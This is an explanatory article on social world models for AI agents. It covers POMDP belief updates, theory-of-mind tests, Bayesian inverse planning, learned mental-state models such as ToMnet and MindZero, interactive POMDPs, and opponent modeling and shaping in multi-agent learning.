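# Social world models for AI agents: representing beliefs, intentions, relationships and group norms

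## What is a social world model, and what does it have to represent?

A social world model represents what other agents, whether people or machines, believe, want and intend, how they relate to one another, and what their group expects of them. It also predicts how all of this and the agents' behaviour will change. Researchers in artificial intelligence want such models for systems that negotiate, tutor, mediate or share a workplace with people, because the result of an action in those settings depends largely on how people interpret it. The idea combines two older concepts: the world model from machine learning, which is an internal simulator of an environment, and theory of mind from psychology, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to oneself and others.

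### World models and hidden states

In its simplest form, a world model predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses this definition and distinguishes the model, which predicts what each action would lead to, from the agent, which chooses an action. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the history of this idea from Craik to present-day robotics.

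Agents seldom see the whole state. The standard model of acting with partial information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states x that the agent cannot observe directly, a set of actions a, and a set of observations o. A transition rule T(x′ | x, a) gives the probability of each next state x′, and an observation rule O(o | x) gives the probability of each observation in a given state. A POMDP also includes a reward and a discount on later rewards, which are used for planning but not for prediction. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the next step.

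Since the state is hidden, the agent keeps a belief b, which is a probability for every state the world might be in, and revises it after each action and observation:

b′(x′) ∝ O(o | x′) · Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) · b(x)

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor in front gives more weight to states that make the agent's new observation more likely, and the sign ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to one. For example, a robot pushes a door it knows is shut. A push opens the door 40 per cent of the time, and the robot's camera reports "open" for 90 per cent of open doors and, wrongly, for 20 per cent of shut ones. If the camera reports "open" after the push, the weights are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for open and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for shut. Scaled to add up to one, they become 0.75 and 0.25, so the robot should be 75 per cent confident that the door is open.

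### Other people's beliefs as part of the state

When a scene includes people, the model's state should include their opinions, because these drive what happens next. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a physical model, whose state lists positions, sizes and materials, from a mental or social model, which adds beliefs, intentions and emotions to these.

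Humans begin to do this at around three to four years of age. How they do it is disputed, and *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) sets out the main accounts. According to theory-theory, children form hypotheses about minds and test them. Simulation theory holds that people apply their own reasoning to somebody else's beliefs and desires. Modular theories posit a specialised mechanism in the brain. The dispute matters to engineers because they have to decide what a machine should assume about a person it has never met. Cuzzolin takes the simulationist answer for that case, which is that a machine without evidence should start from its own way of thinking.

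The classic check on theory of mind is the false-belief test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. The task is to predict where Sally will look when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. Getting this right requires a record of Sally's belief that is separate from the marble's actual location. The belief has to be false for the test to be informative, because if it were true, the marble's location alone would be enough to predict where she looks.

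Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief because it is about the world. A second-order belief is about what someone else believes. *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Evelyn puts a persimmon in a basket, Amelia visits the garden and leaves, and Evelyn then moves the fruit to a bucket. Evelyn knows the fruit is in the bucket, but Amelia left before the move, so Amelia thinks Evelyn will look in the basket. The paper shows a failure in which a written record of the story wrongly listed Amelia as a witness to the move, and the answer given was the bucket. Solving such puzzles depends heavily on tracking who was present for each event.

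The word "belief" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In a POMDP, a belief is the agent's own probability distribution over states, while in theory of mind it is something the agent attributes to someone else. A social world model needs both at once. For example, a robot may be 90 per cent confident that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket.

### Two predictions and one office

Zhou and colleagues extend the POMDP to several agents who each see part of the situation. From the standpoint of one of them, agent i, a social world model computes two things:

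p(A₋ᵢ | S)

p(S′ | S, A₋ᵢ, aᵢ)

S is the social state, A₋ᵢ stands for the actions of everyone except i, aᵢ is i's own action, and S′ is the next state. The upper line, the action term, predicts what the others will do, and the lower line, the update term, predicts the situation once everybody has acted. Zhou and colleagues also count introspection as observation, so each agent has external observations, such as seeing somebody leave a room, and introspective ones, such as noticing its own goals and emotions. One agent's introspection is hidden state for all the others, so they have to infer it.

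Agent i's own action is missing from the action term. Within a single step everyone moves at once, so nobody can yet be reacting to i. A forecast of a reaction therefore has to run the action term, then the update term, and then the action term again on the new state:

p(A′₋ᵢ | S, aᵢ) = Σ p(A′₋ᵢ | S′) · p(S′ | S, A₋ᵢ, aᵢ) · p(A₋ᵢ | S)

with the sum running over the others' present actions and the possible next states. An error in the update term, say about what a message does to its reader's beliefs, passes straight into the forecast of the reply.

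An invented office scene shows what each part of S contributes. Ana moves her team's shared budget folder from "Projects" to "Finance" while her manager, Ben, is out. The team expects anyone who moves a shared folder to tell the others, but Ana has told nobody by the time Ben comes back at noon.

A purely physical model of this office includes the folder's location, the access rights and the shortcuts on Ben's screen. It correctly predicts the result of every click, including that "Finance" contains the folder and that the old shortcut produces an error. But it has no basis for predicting which click Ben will make. A planner that used it to guess his route would probably predict that he goes directly to "Finance", where he has no reason to look.

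If the model also includes Ben's belief that the folder is in "Projects", where he last saw it, it can predict that he will go there and hit the error. The update term then has a belief to update. After the error, Ben believes that the folder is no longer there, but he does not know whether somebody moved it or deleted it.

How much this matters to Ben depends on his goal, even when his belief about the folder is the same. If he needs a figure for a client call at one o'clock, he will search the whole drive and interrupt people. If he only meant to file a receipt, he may leave it until tomorrow.

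Ben's relationship with Ana affects whom he turns to and what tone he takes. As her manager, he can instruct her to put the folder back, whereas a colleague could only ask. His response also depends on how much he trusts her. If Ana has reorganised files sensibly before, he will probably ask her where the folder went. If she has lost some, he may ask the IT desk for a backup before speaking to her.

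Because the team expects notice, Ana's silence is an omission, which it would not be in a team without that norm. Ben can hold it against her or remind the whole team of the rule, including people who never touched the folder. The norm also changes the forecast for Ana, who may well send a late note before noon if she remembers the norm. If she does, the update term corrects Ben's belief and records the breach as partly repaired, and the action term now predicts that he will open "Finance", perhaps with some annoyance. A model needs all four additions to compare "send the note" with "say nothing".

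### Individuals, relationships and groups

Of these additions, beliefs and goals belong to an individual, trust and authority to a relationship, and the expectation of notice to the group. *World Models Should Prioritize the Unification of Physical and Social Dynamics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same three levels, but places communication and strategic encounters alongside relationships at the middle level. The paper's formal state covers less than its prose does, containing only the physical environment, a physical and a social part for each agent, and a social part for each ordered pair of agents. The order matters because Ben's trust in Ana may differ from hers in him. Including both directions makes the state grow quickly, and a team of ten has 90 such pairs.

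No part of that state belongs to the group as a whole. The model could store the team's norm as beliefs held by each member about how the others should act and what they expect in return. This matches how norms work, but it requires tracking second-order beliefs for everyone. The norm fits poorly in the pairwise parts because the expectation of notice would remain if Ben left and another manager took over.

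Zhang and colleagues mainly argue that one model should make both physical and social predictions. In their example of city traffic, a model of vehicle motion alone will fail because stressed drivers and drivers who ignore the rules change how the vehicles move. Physical conditions also affect social behavior, as when scarce resources strain cooperation. They therefore call for a single transition rule over the joint physical and social state, and reject adding a social forecast to a physical one. The office scene supports them on a small scale, since a software error changes Ben's mind, and that change determines where the folder ends up. But theirs is a position paper that reports no experiments, and whether one joint model would predict better than two that exchange results is an open question.

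### How social prediction differs from physical prediction

Chu and colleagues name three properties of the social world: opacity, reflexivity and normativity. Opacity means that agents cannot observe each other's mental states. On its own, this separates the social world from the physical one only by degree, because physical states are often hidden too, which is why POMDPs exist. But a robot can walk up to a door and check it, whereas a person's own account of what they think is one more action to interpret. When Chu and colleagues first introduce the social domain, they distinguish it by reflexivity and normativity alone.

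Reflexivity means that beliefs about a social situation, including forecasts, change the situation. For example, if an office assistant flags Ana as likely to move folders without notice, Ben might withdraw her editing rights. Ana then can't move the folders, so her behavior can no longer show whether the forecast was right. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* treats this as a reason to restrict social world models to bounded systems, such as small teams with known participants, rules and time horizons. It does not count an unconstrained simulation of a nation as a world model. Chu and colleagues are more permissive, and their survey of social simulators includes a 2024 system with one million simulated agents.

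Normativity means that shared ideas of what should happen partly govern what does happen. This changes what counts as a prediction error. A physics engine can flag any forecast in which one solid object passes through another, because the physical law has no exceptions, but norms have many. A forecast in which Ana says nothing is acceptable, and becomes suspicious only if everyone finds out and there are no consequences. Chu and colleagues propose giving a low score to simulated futures in which an agent breaks a promise without explanation, renegotiation or sanction. This can only be a soft penalty, because people in real offices let many breaches pass. Zhang and colleagues add that social regularities are conditional, since whether a promise raises trust depends on the culture, the history between the two people and how sincere the promise seems.

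### What researchers mean by the term

The term "social world model" refers to several things. Zhou and colleagues represent the state as an explicit record, in text and symbols, of what each agent observes, thinks and does at each step. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025), a research programme from Meta, describes a similar "mental world model", which records in words a person's attention, memory, intentions, goals and emotions, and their beliefs about the world and other people's minds. Developers can read and correct such records.

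Others use the term for a pattern that emerges in a network during training without anyone designing it. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 language models for signs that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words) draw on shared mechanisms inside the trained network. Researchers have to search for this kind of social world model, and finding one would not show that the network uses it when it answers.

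A third usage is the coupled simulator, which links physical changes with changes in beliefs and other mental states. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this usage to Fei and Zhao, whose term is "mental world modeling". The joint model that Zhang and colleagues call for is also a coupled simulator.

The narrowest definition leaves out mental states. In *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, Jiang and Wang (2026) reserve the term for the component that predicts how a counterpart will respond to each move a system might make. They distinguish this from recognising that the counterpart is frustrated, which is an estimate of the present, and from getting a good deal, which a negotiator can do without accurate forecasts. Pham and colleagues build a similar model, which lists several possible responses to each candidate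 action, with their probabilities and consequences, and does not try to reconstruct private mental states. In their example, a seller chooses between asking $90 and asking $80. The buyer would probably accept either price, so a model that predicts only the most likely reply would lead the seller to ask $90. But the probability of acceptance is 60 per cent at $90 and 90 per cent at $80, so the expected revenues are $54 and $72, and $80 is the better price.

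The narrow definition has the advantage that anyone can check it, because replies, unlike beliefs, are visible. It would work less well when circumstances change. If Ana's team abolished its rule about notice, a model with an entry for the rule could delete that entry, while a model trained only on past replies would keep predicting that Ben will complain until it had seen enough new ones. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* sets a minimum that applies to all these usages, requiring an internal representation of state, a rule for how the state changes, and testable predictions. Even an accurate list of what Ben believes at noon does not meet this minimum unless it comes with a way to work out what he will believe at five past.

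## How can a machine work out what another agent believes and wants?

A social world model must represent what Ben believes separately from what he wants, and it usually has to infer both from his behaviour alone. One established method, inverse planning, infers the beliefs and desires that would make his actions sensible. Bayesian versions of it remain the mainstream way to represent uncertainty about other minds, according to Cuzzolin. Later systems learn the inference from examples or use a language model to generate possibilities for what the person might be thinking. The methods differ in how much a designer must specify in advance, and in whether someone can change a belief inside the model and see what the agent would then do.

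### Running a planner backwards

A planner takes a goal and a map and works out which way to go. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, start from the route and work back to the goal. Their agents move through a small maze with possible goals marked A, B and C. Each step has a cost in proportion to its length until the agent arrives, so the best plan is the shortest path. For every available move the planner computes a value Q, which is the expected remaining cost with a minus sign, and the agent then moves with probability

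P(action | goal, maze) ∝ exp(β · Q(action))

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best move. At zero it moves at random, and at high values it almost never takes a detour. Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) · P(goal | maze)

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between the agent and the goals, and the agent walks around the wall. Going through the gap would have been a quicker way to reach B, so B becomes less likely. If the wall were solid, walking around it would be a sensible way to reach B, and the same walk would count much less against B. How strongly a movement counts for or against a goal depends on the alternatives the agent passed up, which the planner supplies.

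Sixteen participants watched 99 such animations, which paused partway, and rated how likely each goal was. A model that allowed the agent to change its goal midway correlated with their average ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.82 for a model with a single fixed goal. However, a crude rule that the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards reached 0.96, so most of the animations could be explained without a planner. The rule failed when earlier steps gave a clearer sign of the goal than the latest ones. For example, after a detour around a wall with a gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, while the rule rated them about equal.

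*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) used the same inversion to infer whether one agent is helping or hindering another. But the maze model infers only goals. It assumes that the agent sees the whole maze and therefore has no false beliefs, so it cannot represent Sally looking for her marble in the wrong place.

### The food-truck experiment

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption by modelling the agent as a POMDP planner. In its main scenario, a student leaves the office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots, one in plain view and the other behind a building. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it, looks around the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.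 Although no Mexican truck appears, observers conclude that the student likes Mexican food best and expected to find that truck behind the building.

For a single action, the model's calculation is

p(b₀, b₁, d, v, s | a) ∝ p(a | b₁, d) · p(b₁ | v, b₀) · p(v | s) · p(b₀, d, s)

The factor on the far right is the prior over the student's initial belief b₀, the desires d and the situation s. Next, p(v | s) gives what the student can see, v, from a given position. The factor p(b₁ | v, b₀) updates the initial belief using v, and p(a | b₁, d) is the noisy planner again, now applied to the student's belief instead of the facts. Walking past the Korean truck takes extra steps, so it makes sense only if the student expects something better around the corner. Turning back from the Lebanese truck shows that the student hoped for a different one, which leaves the Mexican truck.

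Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios of this kind. In another experiment, 176 people saw only the path of an agent whose food preferences they knew, and inferred where three food carts stood. The table shows how their average judgements correlate with the full model, two versions that each lack one part of it, and a set of weights that maps movements directly to ratings. All correlations are on scenarios held out from fitting.

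| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Movement cues predicted people's judgments about beliefs as well as the full model did, which weakens the claim that people must run a planner in their heads. But the cues needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 new ones for the second, and they predicted judgments about desires and cart locations poorly. The better argument for inverse planning is that one set of principles fits people's judgments about beliefs, desires and cart locations.

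These correlations measure agreement with human observers. They cannot measure accuracy, because the student was a triangle on a screen and had no actual beliefs. A machine that has to predict a real person needs more than agreement with observers, because observers can agree with each other and still misread that person.

### One action, two explanations

A single action may reveal little about what someone believes and wants, as an invented example shows. Bob walks past the office kitchen to a café. The kitchen has a coffee machine, but only the café sells tea. Before seeing this, an observer assigns a probability of 0.8 to Bob wanting coffee and 0.2 to him wanting tea. The observer also assigns an independent probability of 0.1 to Bob believing the machine is broken. If Bob wants coffee and thinks the machine works, he walks past the kitchen with probability 0.1. Otherwise, he has a reason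 to go to the café, and the probability is 0.8.

| Bob wants | He thinks the machine | Prior | Probability of walking past | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | works | 0.72 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.24 |
| coffee | is broken | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.22 |
| tea | works | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.49 |
| tea | is broken | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.296, and dividing each by this sum gives the posterior. The two tea rows add up to a probability of 0.54 that Bob wants tea, up from 0.20. The probability that he believes the machine is broken has risen from 0.10 to 0.27. Either would explain the walk, so the walk is evidence for both and doesn't separate the belief from the desire. A model that assumed Bob knows the facts, as the 2009 maze model does, would explain the walk only by his desire. If the machine works, that model would give tea a probability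 of 0.67.

Watching Bob take the same walk again will not help the observer choose between "wants tea, thinks the machine works" and "wants coffee, thinks it is broken". Both explanations give the walk the same probability, so the first stays 2.25 times as likely as the second however many times he repeats it. The observer needs to see an action whose probability differs between them, such as what Bob orders. If he orders tea, the probability that he thinks the machine is broken falls back to 0.10, since wanting tea fully explains the walk. If he orders coffee, it rises to 0.47. The student's return to the Korean truck was informative in the same way. When the student went straight to the near truck, neither the participants nor the model could infer much about the other preferences.

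The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change Bob's route. Telling him that the coffee machine works would help only if he wants coffee and thinks the machine is broken, which has a probability of 0.22. Stocking tea in the kitchen would help only if he wants tea, which has a probability of 0.54.

### Learning the inference from examples

Inverse planning requires someone to write the planner, set penalties for actions and list the possible beliefs in advance. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to do without these. Its character net condenses an agent's past episodes into a vector, or embedding. Its mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far, also using the character embedding as input. A prediction net combines both embeddings with the current state to predict the agent's next move, the objects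 it will pick up and the places it will visit.

ToMnet uses meta-learning, which here means learning how to learn about agents. During training, it observes many different agents and learns to predict what each will do, without access to their rewards or decision rules. The network's weights store what the agents have in common, much like a prior, and the embeddings store what distinguishes each agent.

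The simplest test used an 11 × 11 grid and agents that moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for going up, down, left or right or staying put. In one population, almost every agent strongly favoured a single move. After seeing such an agent move once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.96 that it will make the same move again. In a much more erratic population, the probability is 0.25, barely above the 0.20 for a random guess. Networks trained on populations like these came close to the ideal predictions. But a network trained on one population and tested on another still used the prior from its training population, which made its predictions less accurate. This would also be a risk for a system trained on the habits of one group of people and used with another.

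Further tests used agents that planned towards goals and agents with a limited view of the grid, trained by reinforcement learning. ToMnet learned to infer goals from a few examples and passed a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test. When trained on the agents' beliefs, it could also output them explicitly.

This was a striking result for 2018, but Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that such an embedding may mix belief-like and desire-like information without giving either its own place. Nobody can edit the embedding to change only the belief that the café is open. The version that reports beliefs does not solve this, because it outputs the belief alongside the predicted action, and changing the reported belief does not change the prediction.

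### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Language models can suggest plausible beliefs for almost any situation, which is another way to avoid listing them by hand. ThoughtTracing (Kim et al., 2025) keeps several hypotheses about a person's mental state and updates them as events unfold. AutoToM, from the same year, also automates the design of the agent model, including the choice of mental variables, and then applies Bayesian inverse planning.

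Both methods repeat this work for every answer, which is slow, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) left them out of the live assistance tests in *MindZero*. On question answering, both scored below MindZero and used more computation. The comparison with AutoToM is probably fair, since largely the same team developed it.

MindZero moves the work into training. A small language model watches a person's actions and outputs several hypotheses mᵢ about that person's mental state, with a probability qᵢ for each. Nobody has to label the right answer, because the reward depends only on how well the hypotheses explain the actions:

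R = Σ qᵢ · [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

A planner or a larger language model estimates how likely the actions would be under each hypothesis. The prior P(mᵢ) is either uniform or estimated by a language model. The last term, the entropy, favours spreading probability over several hypotheses.

In Bob's case, assigning all the probability to "wants tea, thinks the machine works" scores log 0.144, or −1.94. The posterior in the table scores log 0.296, or −1.22, which is the highest score possible for any division of probability among those four hypotheses. Training therefore pushes the model towards producing the same answer as Bayes' rule in one pass.

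In the main test, a helper watched a simulated person do household tasks, guessed the goal and fetched things. The score, called speedup, is the time the person needs alone divided by the time needed with help, minus one. With the small open model Qwen3-4B guessing the goals, the speedup was 2.3 per cent before MindZero training and 19.1 per cent after. Gemini-3-Flash reached 17.7 per cent and GPT-5.2 reached 9.4 per cent. Both ran without extended reasoning because the helper had to act in real time. Training helped Llama-3.2-3B much less. It first had to learn the output format from another model's answers, and it reached only 4.3 per cent.

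Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the entropy term, the speedup fell from 19.1 to 5.2 per cent because the model settled on one guess too early. Using a single hypothesis instead of several reduced it to 10.3 per cent. Removing the prior lowered the speedup by only about two points, but only the prior counts against implausible hypotheses that make almost any action look likely, such as that the person wants every object in the house.

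In a test with 12 human participants, MindZero produced a speedup of 19.7 per cent and Gemini-3-Flash 23.4 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, but with standard errors of about six points, the study was too small to show that the two are equally good. In a gridworld version with simulated people, MindZero produced speedups of 23 to 24.5 per cent, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash produced no speedup because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around. This gap may overstate MindZero's advantage, because its prompt included a hint that the person always goes to the nearer object first, and the other models' prompts did not.

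### What if this agent believed otherwise?

Doering and colleagues built their system around the question that cannot be answered from ToMnet's embeddings. Their simulated pedestrians move among 24 places in six categories, such as food and classes. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places it believes are open. All 24 places are actually open, so every false belief is that a place is closed. The pedestrian picks a category, then a place in it that it believes is open, and takes roughly the shortest path there.

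The model estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past trips. It estimates the pedestrian's beliefs by comparing those trips with five recent ones, because a pedestrian who suddenly stops visiting a favourite place may think it has closed. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and an embedding of the current path. A user can change either estimate before this step and get a new prediction. Training uses the true preferences and beliefs from the simulator, which nobody has for real pedestrians.

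Halfway along a pedestrian's path, the model picked the right destination out of 24 in 36.3 per cent of cases. An inverse planner whose assumptions about movement matched the simulator scored 34.8 per cent, although it did better than the model on unfamiliar pedestrians, with 40.4 per cent against 36.1. By the end of the path, the planner was far more accurate, with 93.1 per cent against the model's 55.6. When pedestrians had combinations of false beliefs that were absent from training, the model scored 34.4 per cent at the halfway point. A similar network with the same training labels, but no restriction on what information reached the destination predictor, scored 28.5 per cent, so forcing the prediction through explicit beliefs and preferences did not make it less accurate.

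Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a profile for another category moved an average of 34 percentage points of probability to places in that category. Changing the beliefs had much less effect. Marking the destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian never sets out for a place it believes is closed, so the probability should have dropped to zero. Removing the belief component changed the model's accuracy by less than one point, which suggests that the destination predictor had learned to rely mostly on the preferences and the path.

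The belief estimates were also poor. They were right for 76.1 per cent of entries, but guessing "open" every time would have scored at least 79 per cent, because at most five of the 24 places were ever believed closed. On a measure that counts only how well the model finds the false beliefs, it scored 33 per cent, while always guessing "open" scores zero. Doering and colleagues also made the same edits inside the simulator and used it to generate new destinations. The model's top prediction matched the simulator's destination in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the condition, with the best results for changed preferences. An explicit variable can be edited to predict what an agent would do if it believed otherwise, but the prediction is only as good as the model's representation of how that belief affects behaviour.

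### Cost, hypotheses and the assumption of rationality

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues compared 19 methods and described a trade-off between interpretability and efficiency. Exact planning in a POMDP quickly becomes infeasible as the number of states grows, and even the food-truck experiments used approximate solvers. MindZero eases this trade-off because it outputs readable hypotheses while using about as much compute to run as the untrained model. The extra computation happens during training, which for the household tasks needed a 235-billion-parameter model to score the hypotheses.

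The designer still largely has to choose the hypotheses. MindZero's household prompt allows five kinds of task, eleven kinds of object and five places to put them. The pedestrian model is limited to 24 places. If the true explanation is missing from the list, Bayes' rule divides the probability among the wrong ones and may give one of them a high probability.

The assumption that people act sensibly creates a similar problem. In Bob's case, it sets the probability that he walks past a working coffee machine for no particular reason at 0.1. If he likes fresh air and the true figure is 0.4, then after one walk the probability that he wants tea is 0.31 rather than 0.54. If he goes to the café every morning out of habit, a model that treats each unexplained walk as an independent accident will, after five days, assign a probability of more than 99.9 per cent to him either wanting tea or thinking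 the machine is broken. Lowering β would not fix this, because it makes an agent's mistakes more frequent but leaves them random, whereas people repeat the same ones.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built ToMnet partly to avoid this assumption, and allowed for agents with systematic biases and poor decision rules. A trained network can learn that people go to the café by habit if its training data include people who do. With inverse planning, somebody has to add the habit to the model, but the model can then make predictions for an office where nobody has collected data.

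The food-truck experiments avoided the hardest cases. The analysis excluded five of the 78 scenarios because they showed behaviour that no rational agent would produce. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that psychology experiments often find people departing from the rational ideal, but suggest that people may plan well when walking towards food, because the task is simple and ancient. They add that people may overestimate how rational others are. If so, inverse planning could be an excellent model of how Ana judges Ben but a poor model of Ben himself. A system could use it to predict what Ana will conclude about Ben, but would need a better model of Ben to predict what he will do.

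Neither the food-truck model nor MindZero allows for a person who reasons about the observer. If Bob learns that his manager counts his trips to the café, he may start using the kitchen whether or not he wants tea, and where he walks will no longer be evidence of what he wants to drink.

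## What changes when the other agents are also reasoning and learning?

When two agents reason about each other, the best action for one depends on what the other will do, which depends on the other's model of the first, and so on. Once Bob knows that his manager counts his trips to the café, for example, the manager has to work out what Bob expects a trip to suggest, and Bob can try to anticipate that too. If a partner also learns from an agent's behaviour, the agent's model of the partner gradually goes out of date.

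### Models inside models

The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, puts the regress into the state. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, which first appeared in 2005, pair every physical state s with every candidate model m of the other agent. A candidate can be as simple as "acts at random", or it can attribute beliefs, preferences and rational planning to the other agent. After acting and observing, agent i revises the probability of each pair:

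b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(aⱼ | m) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The sum runs over the earlier states and models, the actions aⱼ open to agent j, and the observations oⱼ that would turn model m into m′. Two factors are not in the ordinary POMDP update. P(aⱼ | m) predicts j's action from the candidate model, and Oⱼ predicts what j will observe, which determines what j will believe next. Agent i can change j's beliefs only through something j observes, so the framework rules out what its designers call "mind control". In the office, Ana's late note corrects Ben's belief only if he reads it.

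A two-player tiger game shows what the extra models contribute. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other a prize. A player gains 10 points for opening the prize door, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 for listening. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85 per cent of the time. Whenever either player opens a door, the game randomly chooses a new door for the tiger, which may be the same one. A listener may also hear a creak, which indicates with 90 per cent accuracy whether the other player has opened a door, and which one.

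Suppose player i hears a growl from the left, listens again, and hears a second growl from the left together with a creak. Two growls alone would make it 97 per cent likely that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right-hand door would be worth 6.7 on average. But if the other player has just opened a door, the first growl is no longer evidence of where the tiger is. A player who treats the other as noise, opening each door 10 per cent of the time, should be 89.6 per cent confident that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth −1.4 on average, slightly worse than listening.

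Player i can do better by considering what the other player knows. Someone who has heard only one growl is at most 85 per cent sure where the tiger is, and at that level opening a door is worth −6.5. A sensible player would therefore still be listening, so the creak was probably a mishearing, and i should open the right door after all. (These figures look only one move ahead.)

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut off the regress at a fixed depth. An agent at level 0 treats everyone else as noise, an agent at level 1 models the others as level 0, and so on. With M candidate models at each level and a depth of l, the agent has to solve about M^l planning problems, because each candidate contains its own set of candidates. With ten models, that is about 1,000 problems at depth three and about 100,000 at depth five. Each is a POMDP, which is hard to solve even on its own.

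*Interactive POMDP Lite*, a 2013 paper on making the method practical, gives three reasons the method requires so much computation: the state includes the other agent's beliefs, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the planning horizon, and nesting makes both problems worse. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) make beliefs easier to represent by following a sample of them at each level of nesting, but this does not reduce the number of plans.

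The cut-off also limits what an agent can predict, since a more sophisticated opponent may act in ways that none of the agent's models allow for. Adding levels cannot remove this limit, because an agent that was always optimal would have to model the other agent's model of it, which leads to a self-reference problem similar to the halting problem.

### Learning against a partner who learns

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards by trial and error. Each follows a policy π, a rule that gives the probability of every action in a given state. From the standpoint of agent 1, the environment's transition rule has agent 2's policy inside it:

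T(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) · T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

The sum is over agent 2's actions. If π₂ never changes, agent 1 can treat agent 2 as part of the environment and learn as if it were alone. If agent 2 is also learning, the left-hand side changes even though the rules of the game stay the same. For example, a delivery robot meets the same colleague in a corridor every day, and they pass safely if both step to their own left. The colleague steps left 80 per cent of the time, so the robot learns to step left too. If the colleague has meanwhile noticed the collisions and started stepping right 70 per cent of the time, the robot's success rate falls to 30 per cent, even though the corridor looks the same.

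One response is to devote part of the learner's network to the other agent. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) adds a second network that condenses the opponent's past moves into a vector, which the learner uses when evaluating its actions. The test was a simple soccer game against an opponent that chose between attacking and defending at the start of each game. Against the attacking opponent, a learner that treated the opponent as part of the environment averaged a reward of 0.81, two versions with the opponent network averaged about 0.87, and a specialist trained only against attackers averaged 0.90. Against the defending opponent, the opponent network gave no advantage.

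He and colleagues also trained the opponent network to predict the opponent's next action. This raised one version's average reward across all games from 0.660 to 0.672 and lowered the other's from 0.675 to 0.664. A summary of the opponent can therefore be useful without an explicit prediction of its moves. But this opponent only switched between two fixed strategies, so the study did not test the harder case of an opponent that learns.

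Opponent shaping deals with learning directly. An ordinary learner adjusts its own parameters θ₁ to increase its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), taking the opponent's parameters θ₂ as given. LOLA, the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, increases this instead:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the step the opponent is about to take to improve its own reward V₂, and η sets the step size. Because this step depends on θ₁, agent 1 can influence what the opponent learns by changing its own policy.

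In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get −1 each per round and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, that player gets 0 and the other gets −3. Against a player who always defects, cooperating earns −3 per round instead of −2, so a learning opponent learns to defect. Tit-for-tat begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Always cooperating against it earns −1 per round, while always defecting earns 0 in the first round and −2 in each round after that. By moving towards tit-for-tat, a LOLA agent makes cooperation more rewarding for its opponent than defection, and then benefits when the opponent learns to cooperate.

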